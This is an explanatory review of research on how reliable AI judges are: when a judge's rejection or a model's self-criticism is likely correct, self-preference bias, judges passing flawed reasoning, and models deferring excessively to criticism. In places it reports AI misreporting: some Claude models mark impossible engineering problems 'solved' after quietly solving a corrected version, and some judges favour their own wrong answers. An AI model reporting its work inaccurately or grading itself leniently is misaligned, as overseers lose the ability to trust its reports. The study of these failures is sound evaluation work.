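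Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, using only sums of single-digit numbers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about studies that explain a model's behaviour with a small set of connections. It examines a well-known set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, that other researchers had identified as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. These heads reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15% of its errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched for connections using only cases that the models judged correctly, so they may have missed parts that produce wrong verdicts. This is less worrying because their experiment with layer 22 changed verdicts on cases where the model had been failing.

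A model's verdict can also depend on the format in which it is requested. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-12B about two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Using a related patching method on five open models, the researchers found that ratings and yes-or-no answers share a set of components in the middle and later layers. Other components near the output then turn the shared assessment into a number or a word.

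In a study of 17 attention heads in Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, three were involved in both ratings and yes-or-no answers, nine only in ratings and five only in yes-or-no answers. A model might therefore reject its answer in one format and give it a respectable score in another, even if its underlying assessment hasn't changed. The study compared two ways of judging, so it doesn't show that producing an answer and judging it use separate components. But the result is a reason to repeat a check in a second format before treating a rejection as meaningful.

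### How models learn facts

On factual questions, models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, made up 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten rewordings of each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could state each fact, accept a correct version of it and reject a false one.

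In all four model families, models learned to check facts before they could state them. At some points a model could verify facts well above chance but state almost none. More training usually closed this gap, although it never fully closed in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. This makes sense because a model has to produce the right sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary to state a fact, but only has to choose between two labels to check one. Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference to human memory, where people can recognise a name they couldn't recall.

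Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the original facts fell sharply, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. So a model that saw a fact only a few times in training, or long before training ended, may give the wrong answer and still recognise that it is wrong.

Newer commercial models show a similar pattern. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. It accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If these rates also held for its own answers, then out of every 100 it would reject 10 of the 50 correct ones and 44 of the 50 wrong ones, so about four in five rejections would be correct.

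The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model has more trouble detecting its own mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues measured this difference for Gemma 3 27B with a statistic called d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones and grows as it separates them better. d′ was 1.67 for the model's own answers, 2.57 when the researchers supplied plausible wrong answers, and 5.08 when the wrong answers were unrelated to the question.

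The advantage reverses when facts change. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them on sentences that gave new answers. The models began to state the new answers and almost stopped stating the old ones, but when checking, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answers had become false, and real news often omits this too. When a company appoints a new chief executive, for example, many articles name the new one without mentioning that the old one has left the job. For such facts, it may be safer to ask the model for the current answer than to ask whether an earlier answer is correct.

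Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with questions about the weekly Billboard Hot 100 music chart. They paired a chart position with the wrong song and asked whether the pairing was correct for a given week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held that position in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. The difference was greatest for songs one week away. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because both songs did hold the position at some point and the models may have confused the dates.

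Increasing the commercial models' reasoning effort had little effect on how well they stated the facts or how accurately they checked them overall, though it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Writing out a sum gives a model a result it can use, but more reasoning can't reliably supply a fact the model never learned, such as a basketball score.

### Recognising a flawed question but answering it

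Sometimes a model answers a question without objection but rejects the question when asked to check it. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a classifier tested on equal numbers of positive and negative cases. GPT-4 had to calculate the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, given an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 90% and a recall of 85%. It applied the standard formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly said that the three figures can't all be true.

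Ahn and colleagues collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions from about 100 students. They tested models on 1,000 of these that two annotators both judged impossible to answer as written. The table shows the percentage of questions in which each model recognised the flaw.

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer and to mention any issue that prevents it | Asked whether the question has an issue |
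|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The figures in the last column may exaggerate the models' ability to recognise flaws, because every question in the test was flawed. Without results for sound questions, the table can't show how many objections came from real insight and how many came from being asked to look for a problem.

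Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4's responses to find out why it answered questions that it could recognise as flawed. In about 35% of them, it did the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest. In about 12%, it gave a plausible, helpful-looking reply instead of objecting. The researchers suspect that this happens because models write one token at a time, which never forces them to decide separately whether to answer.

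They therefore trained models, which they call DeIllusionLLM, to start each response with a marker that commits them to either answering the question or diagnosing what is wrong with it. A version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on its own earlier answers and diagnoses recognised 67.8% of the flawed questions when only asked to answer, up from 10.8%. Another version, trained on a GPT model's outputs, gave a diagnosis for about 13% of a set of sound questions about causation, so the method can cause false alarms. The improvement also doesn't prove the suspected cause is right, because training on thousands of flawed questions may simply teach a model to expect them.

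There is better evidence that the relevant information is present inside a model when it starts to answer. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used mathematics and programming questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. They treated a model's internal activity as a point in a space with many dimensions and looked for a direction that separates impossible questions from similar ones with answers. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction did this with an average AUROC of 0.94 before the model had written anything.

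The direction for impossible questions was nearly at a right angle to the one other researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.087, where 0 would mean a right angle and 1 the same direction. When Du and Hu pushed a model's activity along the direction for impossible questions, the model became more likely to object, and pushing the other way made it less likely. In the clearest cases, the effect was 33 to 52 percentage points larger than that of pushing in a random direction. They conclude that the models detect the problem, but that the signal doesn't reach the process that makes them decline. But the experiments cover only one learned form of refusal, and a model may have other ways of declining.

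Ambiguous questions produce a similar pattern. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise ambiguity when asked about it, yet typically answer more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Answering an ambiguous question is often less of a fault than answering an impossible one, since the user may have wanted an answer to the most likely reading.

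Current models are much better at acting on a flaw. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version that a small change had made physically impossible. The prompts didn't warn of flaws, but the models had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7.

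The valid versions check for false alarms, which Ahn and colleagues' test did not do. Thirteen of the 14 models rarely rejected a valid problem, and they named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 correct rejections. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. On these problems, an objection that names a specific flaw deserves more trust than a numerical answer.

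Three recent Claude models still missed 12 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those cases, the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and reported the status "solved". One problem involved a beam whose left end must lift off its support, although a gauge reading indicated that it had moved down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the reading and calculated the lift. An engineer reading the whole reply would see this, but a program reading only the status would get "solved".

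In 14 of the 30 impossible problems, Claude Sonnet 5 instead missed the flaw because it drew the wrong conclusion from a check that should have revealed it. In the beam problem, it took the false gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down. Better reporting wouldn't have been enough in these cases, because the model had not recognised the flaw.

Yang and Wang replaced the status option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 9 in a new run with the original options. But it also solved only 19 of the valid problems, down from 24, and rejected two of them as flawed. Opus 5 went from 12 rejections to 30, although it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in earlier runs with the original options. How often a model rejects a problem can therefore vary a great deal with the reporting format, and even between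 runs with the same prompt.

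## When two verdicts conflict, which is more likely to be wrong?

As a model improves, a larger share of the judge's rejections are mistaken if the judge stays the same. For example, a judge might reject 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the judge rejects 280 of its 400 wrong answers and 60 of its 600 correct ones, so 82% of the rejected answers are wrong.

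Now suppose the model improves and gets 900 right. The same judge rejects 70 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so only 44% of the rejected answers are wrong. If the model gets 980 right, the judge rejects 14 wrong answers and 98 correct ones. The figure falls to 12.5%, which means seven out of eight rejections are mistakes.

### The break-even point

Let a be the producing model's accuracy, d the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f its false-rejection rate. Out of all answers, a fraction (1 − a)d are wrong and rejected, and a fraction af are correct and rejected. Bayes' rule then gives

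P(wrong | rejected) = (1 − a)d / ((1 − a)d + af).

The same rule is easier to use as odds:

odds that a rejected answer is wrong = ((1 − a)/a) × (d/f).

The first factor is the odds that the answer was wrong, before taking the judge's verdict into account. A rejection multiplies those odds by d/f, which is 7 for this judge. A rejection is more likely to be right than wrong when d/f is greater than a/(1 − a), or equivalently when the model's accuracy a is less than d/(d + f), which is 87.5% for this judge. To break even, a judge needs a ratio d/f of only 1.5 if the model is 60% accurate, but 9 if it is 90% accurate and 49 if it is 98% accurate. Even a judge that catches every error of the 98% accurate model must reject less than about 2% of the model's correct answers for its rejections to be right more often than wrong.

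*HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well AI models check citations, gives a realistic example. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, which implies a d/f of only about 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer bad citations but raises far fewer false alarms, so its d/f is about 5 and 9.3% of its flags are correct.

A judge can be worth using even if most of its rejections are mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) measures verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers. When the judge in the example checks the model with 90% accuracy, it accepts 840 answers, of which 810 are correct, so accuracy rises to 96%. The judge also discards 90 correct answers, which matters little if the model can easily try again, but a lot if each answer is a long proof.

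Revising the rejected answers is riskier. Let r be the share of rejected wrong answers that a revision fixes, and h the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives a condition for revision to pay, which in these symbols is

d/f > (a/(1 − a)) × (h/r).

Suppose the model is 90% accurate and revision fixes 30% of the wrong answers that the example judge rejects. Revision then raises overall accuracy only if it makes fewer than about 23% of the rejected correct answers wrong.

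Very accurate models have few errors to fix and many correct answers to spoil. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 had 191 right before the review and 183 after. The review could have fixed at most the nine wrong answers, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones.

### When the judge passes an answer that the model disowns

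The calculation for this conflict also needs the model's own error rates. Let s be the share of its wrong answers that the model disowns, and t the share of its correct answers that it disowns. If the model and the judge make their mistakes independently, then

odds that the answer is wrong = ((1 − a)/a) × ((1 − d)/(1 − f)) × (s/t).

The middle factor is the effect of the judge's pass. For the example judge it is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the model's self-criticism needs a ratio s/t three times as high as it would without the pass. The condition for the model to be more likely right than the judge is

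s/t > (a/(1 − a)) × ((1 − f)/(1 − d)).

In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, s was 32% and t was 2% for Gemma 3 27B, a ratio of 16. About 84% of the answers the model disowned were wrong. If the example judge had passed those same answers, that share would fall to about 63%. The break-even accuracy at this ratio is 84%, so for a model with accuracy above that level and the same ratio, the judge's pass would be the better guide.

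The model's view also matters when it stands by an answer that the judge rejects. The odds that the answer is wrong are then ((1 − a)/a) × (d/f) × ((1 − s)/(1 − t)). The table shows the chance that the answer is wrong at three levels of accuracy, using the example judge and Gemma's rates.

| Accuracy of the producing model | Judge rejects, model's view unknown | Judge rejects, model stands by the answer | Judge passes, model disowns the answer |
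|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| 90% | 44% | 35% | 37% |
| 98% | 12.5% | 9% | 10% |

In both kinds of conflict, the answer is probably wrong if it came from the weakest model and probably right if it came from the strongest. The answering model's accuracy matters more than whether the model or the judge rejected the answer.

Assuming independence probably makes the last column too high. A wrong answer that the judge passes is likely to be subtly wrong, so the model is also less likely to notice the error. The rate s should therefore be estimated from wrong answers that the judge passed, and t from correct answers that it passed.

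Models also differ widely in how often they disown their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and a Claude model only 10.1%. High detection helps only if false alarms are rare. If a model disowned 81.5% of its wrong answers and 40% of its correct ones, the ratio would be about 2, far below Gemma's 16. GPT-3.5 also corrected only 26.8% of its errors, so a model can be right to disown an answer and still fail to produce a correct one.

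### Why one set of rates is not enough

Someone who uses these formulas has to estimate a, and the share of answers that the judge passes is a poor substitute. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem with a judge that has the same error rates as the one above. This judge would pass 66% of the answers from a model that is 60% accurate, and 84% of those from a model that is 90% accurate. If d and f are known, it's possible to work backwards:

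a = (share passed − (1 − d)) / (d − f).

But for strong models, a small error in the share of answers passed greatly changes the estimated chance that a rejected answer is wrong. If the example judge passes 88.8% of answers, the model's accuracy is 98% and that chance is 12.5%. The chance would be 21% if the judge passed 87.8% of answers, and about 2% if it passed 89.8%.

An average can also hide large differences between easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions with 98% accuracy and 1,000 hard ones with 50% accuracy. The judge rejects 70% of wrong answers in both groups, but it rejects 5% of correct answers to easy questions and 30% of correct answers to hard ones. Overall, 65% of the rejected answers are wrong, but the share is 22% for easy questions and 70% for hard ones. An expert who relied on the overall figure would conclude that a rejected answer to an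 easy question was probably wrong, when it was probably correct.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's error rates change with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the producing model. GPT-4o and 14 open models each served as both producing model and judge, on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. The judges saw no reference answers. The paper defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it in 64 attempts each.

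Judges rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder, but how often they accepted wrong answers showed no clear trend. Judges often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they were checking, and on hard problems their own solution was often wrong. In the hard set, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained such a mistake.

The answering model's strength mainly affected how often judges caught its wrong answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to stronger models failing on harder problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or got basic arithmetic wrong, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as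 missing a case, and then build a coherent argument on it.

Both models belonging to the Qwen series may explain some of the drop to 17%, since Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers when the solutions resemble their own. But almost all the judges showed the same pattern, including two models that reason at length before giving a verdict.

So d changes as the producing model improves, even if the judge stays the same. If d fell from 0.7 to 0.17 and f stayed at 0.1, the chance that a rejected answer from a 90% accurate model is wrong would fall from 44% to 16%. However, judges also accepted correct answers slightly more often when they came from stronger models. If f fell to 0.02, the ratio d/f would rise from its original 7 to 8.5, and a rejection would be a little more reliable than before. The judge's passes would still be much less informative, because it would miss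 83% of the errors.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people would trust the judge over the model that produced the answer, because they think checking an answer is easier than producing one. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued this in a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that solving a large logic puzzle can take far longer than confirming a solution, and that people can compare smartphones without being able to build one. A paper for the NeurIPS conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and a dozen to review, yet separate reviewing committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

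Leike also gives exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and reviewing code may be harder than writing it if the code could be malicious and the reviewer can't run it. In a more extreme case from computer science, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A reviewer can avoid this problem by accepting only programs that obviously stop, but will then reject some good ones.

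These examples also use "easier" to mean both quicker and more accurate. Reviewing a paper takes much less time than writing one, but that doesn't make the reviewer's verdict more accurate than the author's. Agreement between committees doesn't make it more accurate either, since both may miss the same error. Deciding who is right in a conflict depends on how accurate the check is, regardless of how much time it saves.

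The advantage of checking also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that filtering answers through a judge helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less on questions about science or general knowledge, where a judge needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to produce it. Matrix multiplication was also hard to check, because the judge has no obvious shortcut.

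Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. One likely reason is that newer models already check their work as they go, so a second check of their own adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

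If judges check an answer by solving the problem themselves, they may overlook bad reasoning that leads to the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test of this called VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions, and introduced one of four flaws while keeping the final answer:

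- They removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information it had no right to.
- They shuffled the steps, so that some used results that came only later.
- They deleted an essential step.
- They had Gemini 3 Flash write a circular argument. One such solution declares that Jeff has 20 trucks because 20 is the number that, when doubled to give the cars, completes his 60 vehicles.

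After checking the results by hand, the researchers had 1,001 flawed solutions. They asked nine models to grade each from 0 to 3, where 3 meant entirely correct, and counted a 3 as a pass. OpenAI's o1 passed 74.8% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 48.4%, DeepSeek R1 46.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 21.1% and Claude Fable 5 16.6%. The other four, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell between o1 and Claude Fable 5. Each of the nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, and none passed more than 2.6% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

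Sun and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the correct final answer. They tested four open models on flawed solutions that the models had accepted. They replaced the model's internal activity at the final answer with activity from a copy of the solution in which the answer was one too high. The reasoning was the same, but 52% to 86% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model.

Part of the gap may come from different grading standards. Models usually caught circular arguments but did poorly with deleted steps. One solution skipped a subtraction, and DeepSeek R1 excused the omission because the student must have done it mentally. A teacher might do the same. But the instructions included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 out of 3, so different standards are a weaker explanation for why models passed shuffled solutions.

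The gap between solving and grading was much smaller for people. In a sample of 195 American adults, participants solved 81% of a set of easier problems and correctly marked down 75% of the flawed solutions, though they were close to chance on deleted steps. Fable 5 correctly marked down 83% on the full set, so people still have a smaller gap but no longer grade better than the best models.

Even when a judge is excellent at spotting wrong answers, its pass can be weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. The nine models withheld full marks from at most 9.5% of the sound solutions, so Fable 5's d/f for flawed reasoning was at least 8.8, and its rejection is good evidence of a flaw. But if o1 passed a proof in which the producing model had reported a gap, the pass would be a poor reason to ignore that report.

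### When the second look deserves more trust

Suppose a judge solves the problem itself, gets it right with probability b, and rejects every answer that differs from its own. If two wrong answers almost never match, the judge rejects nearly all wrong answers, so d is about 1. It also rejects a correct answer whenever its own answer is wrong, so f = 1 − b.

When the judge has no better way to check an answer than solving the problem again, the weaker solver is usually the one that is wrong. Suppose both models are 90% accurate and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects about 100 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so a rejected answer has a 53% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 85% if the judge is 98% accurate and falls to 36% if the judge is 80% accurate.

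The second look deserves much more trust when it can check the answer without solving the problem again. Substituting a number into an equation, for example, can reveal a mistake no matter how hard the equation was to solve. If such a check catches 90% of wrong answers and falsely rejects one correct answer in 1,000, its rejections are more likely right than wrong unless the model that produced the answers is more than about 99.9% accurate. Factual questions often have no such check, so a judge that can look up a reliable source deserves far more trust than one relying on its memory.

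A judge's rejection is also easier to trust when it names the fault, because the expert can then check the fault directly and the judge's record matters much less. Confirming a security flaw that someone has pointed out in a large program may take minutes, while establishing that the program has none may take weeks. A pass can't be checked as quickly, because no single line would show that the rest is sound.

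## What does it tell us when a model stands by its answer or gives it up?

A model may stand by an answer because the answer is right, because it is making the same mistake twice, or because it favours what it wrote itself, which researchers call self-preference. A model that gives up an answer may have found an error or may only be giving way to whoever challenged it.

### Self-preference on questions with known answers

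If a model often prefers its own answers to those of other models, its answers may just be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* separated preference from quality by using questions with known answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects (a sample of MMLU) and short Python tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families acted as judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

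The judge didn't see who had written which answer, and it could pick a winner or declare a tie. The researchers ran each comparison twice, changing the order of the answers. If one run gave a winner and the other a tie, the winner counted as the result. If the runs gave different winners, the result was a tie.

The study defines two measures, both of which use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

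- Legitimate self-preference: of the pairs where the judge prefers its own answer, the share in which that answer is correct.
- Harmful self-preference: of the pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong, the share in which the judge prefers it anyway.

On MATH500, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was right about 97% of the time (the paper's text gives 96.57% and its table 97.3%). When its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its answer is right in 965 out of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 35. If it prefers its own answer in 945 of the 965 and in 30 of the 35, then 97% of its preferences for its own answer are right, but it has also preferred 86% of its wrong answers.

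The 97% therefore mostly reflects how good the model is at mathematics. In the example, its answer has a 96.5% chance of being right, and learning that the model prefers it raises this only to 96.9%. More generally, if a model prefers its own answer in 86% of the cases where it is wrong, that preference can multiply the odds that the answer is right by at most 1/0.86, or about 1.16. We learn more when the model doesn't prefer its own answer. In the example, this happens in 25 pairs, and the answer is wrong in 5 of them, or 20%, compared with 3.5% overall.

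The 86% is an average over the seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The weaker opponents can't have solved many problems that Qwen got wrong, so the figures for them must rest on few cases.

Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. But on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they tended to show more harmful self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B was one exception. It preferred its wrong mathematics answers in 34% of cases, compared with 57% for the much weaker Qwen2.5-3B.

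In these comparisons, the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first. The researchers also let them reason before the verdict, and tested models that DeepSeek had built on similar Llama and Qwen models and trained to reason at length. The table shows harmful self-preference on MATH500, in per cent.

| Judge | Verdict only | Short reasoning | DeepSeek's long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
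| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | 19.3 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0 | 56.2 | 34.6 |

The last column changes both the model and the length of its reasoning, so only the first two columns compare the same model. Reasoning helped less on multiple-choice questions, where Qwen2.5-32B went from 76% to 57% with short reasoning and its long-reasoning version scored 56%. On Python tasks, the corresponding figures were 50%, 30% and 5%. The smaller benefit on multiple-choice questions fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that more reasoning does little for factual recall. The study didn't run this test on Qwen2.5-72B, the model with the 86% result.

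### Self-preference or a repeated mistake?

A judge that got a question wrong may find the correct answer unconvincing no matter who wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure of self-preference is

(probability of voting for its own wrong answer) − (probability of voting for another model's wrong answer),

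where the opponent is the same better answer both times. If the difference is zero, the judge is just bad at this question.

They repeated four earlier studies with this control, covering 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original methods remained. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33%, but it gave other models' wrong answers slightly more. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the exceptions, gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it gave others' wrong answers. (The 54% is an average of vote probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86%.) That 20-point excess was statistically significant but came from only 20 problems. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges still showed a significant excess, including Llama-3.3-70B at 23 points.

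The control is imperfect because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. But when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar, though less precise. They also found that reasoning before the verdict did not consistently reduce self-preference, and some Qwen models showed more of it when they reasoned first. Much of the improvement in the earlier study may therefore have come from better judging in general.

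A model's preference for its own wrong answer misleads anyone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote the answer, or having a similar model make the comparison, can help with favouritism, but neither does much if both models accept the same mistake.

### Grading against objective criteria

Judges increasingly grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or fails. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges still favor their own answers when the criteria are as clear-cut as "no commas". They had 12 models grade their own and each other's answers on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems in which each unit test served as one criterion.

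They calculated how often each judge passed criteria that an answer had failed. They then divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers by models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. It was slightly below 1 for Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-235B. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most weren't clearly different from 1.

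The ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks, because it probably comes from dividing by a small number. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the unit tests correctly, so it probably marked as passed very few of the tests that other models failed. GPT-5's own failures may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its result than of GPT-5's.

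This doesn't rule out repeated mistakes, though. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread it the same way when it grades the code. The study didn't check, as Roytburg and colleagues would have, whether GPT-5 was equally lenient towards other models' code with the same error.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when a judge compared two answers directly than when it graded them separately. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B came from direct comparison. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. More reasoning effort didn't reduce it on IFEval.

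Some models judge their own answers more strictly than other models' answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick was about 30% less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models, while GPT-5 was about 50% more likely to overrate its own. HealthBench has no answer key for the grading criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five models, including Maverick.

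In *aipsy-judge*, a study of psychological safety, Keeman and Keeman (2026) report that two of three judges were harsher than the others on replies from their own model family. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 3,000 replies in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, and the judges graded them from 0 to 5. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each graded their own family's replies about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded Gemini's replies 0.99 points higher than the other two did.

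Claude's result may not be real self-criticism, because Claude was the harshest judge overall. Its average grade across all the replies was 3.67, about 0.64 below the average of the other two judges (4.05 for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.56 for Gemini). If it was only 0.12 below them on its own family's replies, it was more generous to those than to the rest. Gemini's general leniency explains much of its result, but not all of it.

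### When a model sees its earlier answer

A conversation normally contains the model's earlier answers, which can influence what it writes next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this influence separately from the effect of being contradicted. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the question and invited the model to change its answer. It varied three things:

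- The model's first answer was either visible or hidden behind "xx".
- Another model's advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was hidden.
- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 100%.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could combine these freely. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which they adjusted to match how often the model was right.

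Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer added about 0.21 to its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. On an easy task where the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

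*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar effect in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it made the confidence scores more accurate. This is an easy precaution for anyone who wants a model to check its own work.

Opposing advice had too much influence on Gemma. Suppose the model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy q picks the other option. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that it should have afterwards:

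c(1 − q) / (c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q).

If c is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the model's confidence should fall by 0.11, to 0.79. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average by about 2.6 times the correct amount, which in this example would leave it at about 0.63. When the answer was visible, the drop was 2.0 times the correct amount, after adjusting for the boost from seeing the answer. Advice that agreed with the model raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

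A rational model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched even when it was 90% confident and the adviser was only 60% accurate. When the adviser was right only half the time, Gemma still usually switched if its confidence was below 77%.

In an ordinary conversation, the two biases have opposite effects. When Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it, the model was only slightly overconfident on average. The biases nearly offset each other by chance, though, and a different prompt could change that. GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but its token probabilities weren't available, so the researchers couldn't measure how it weighed advice.

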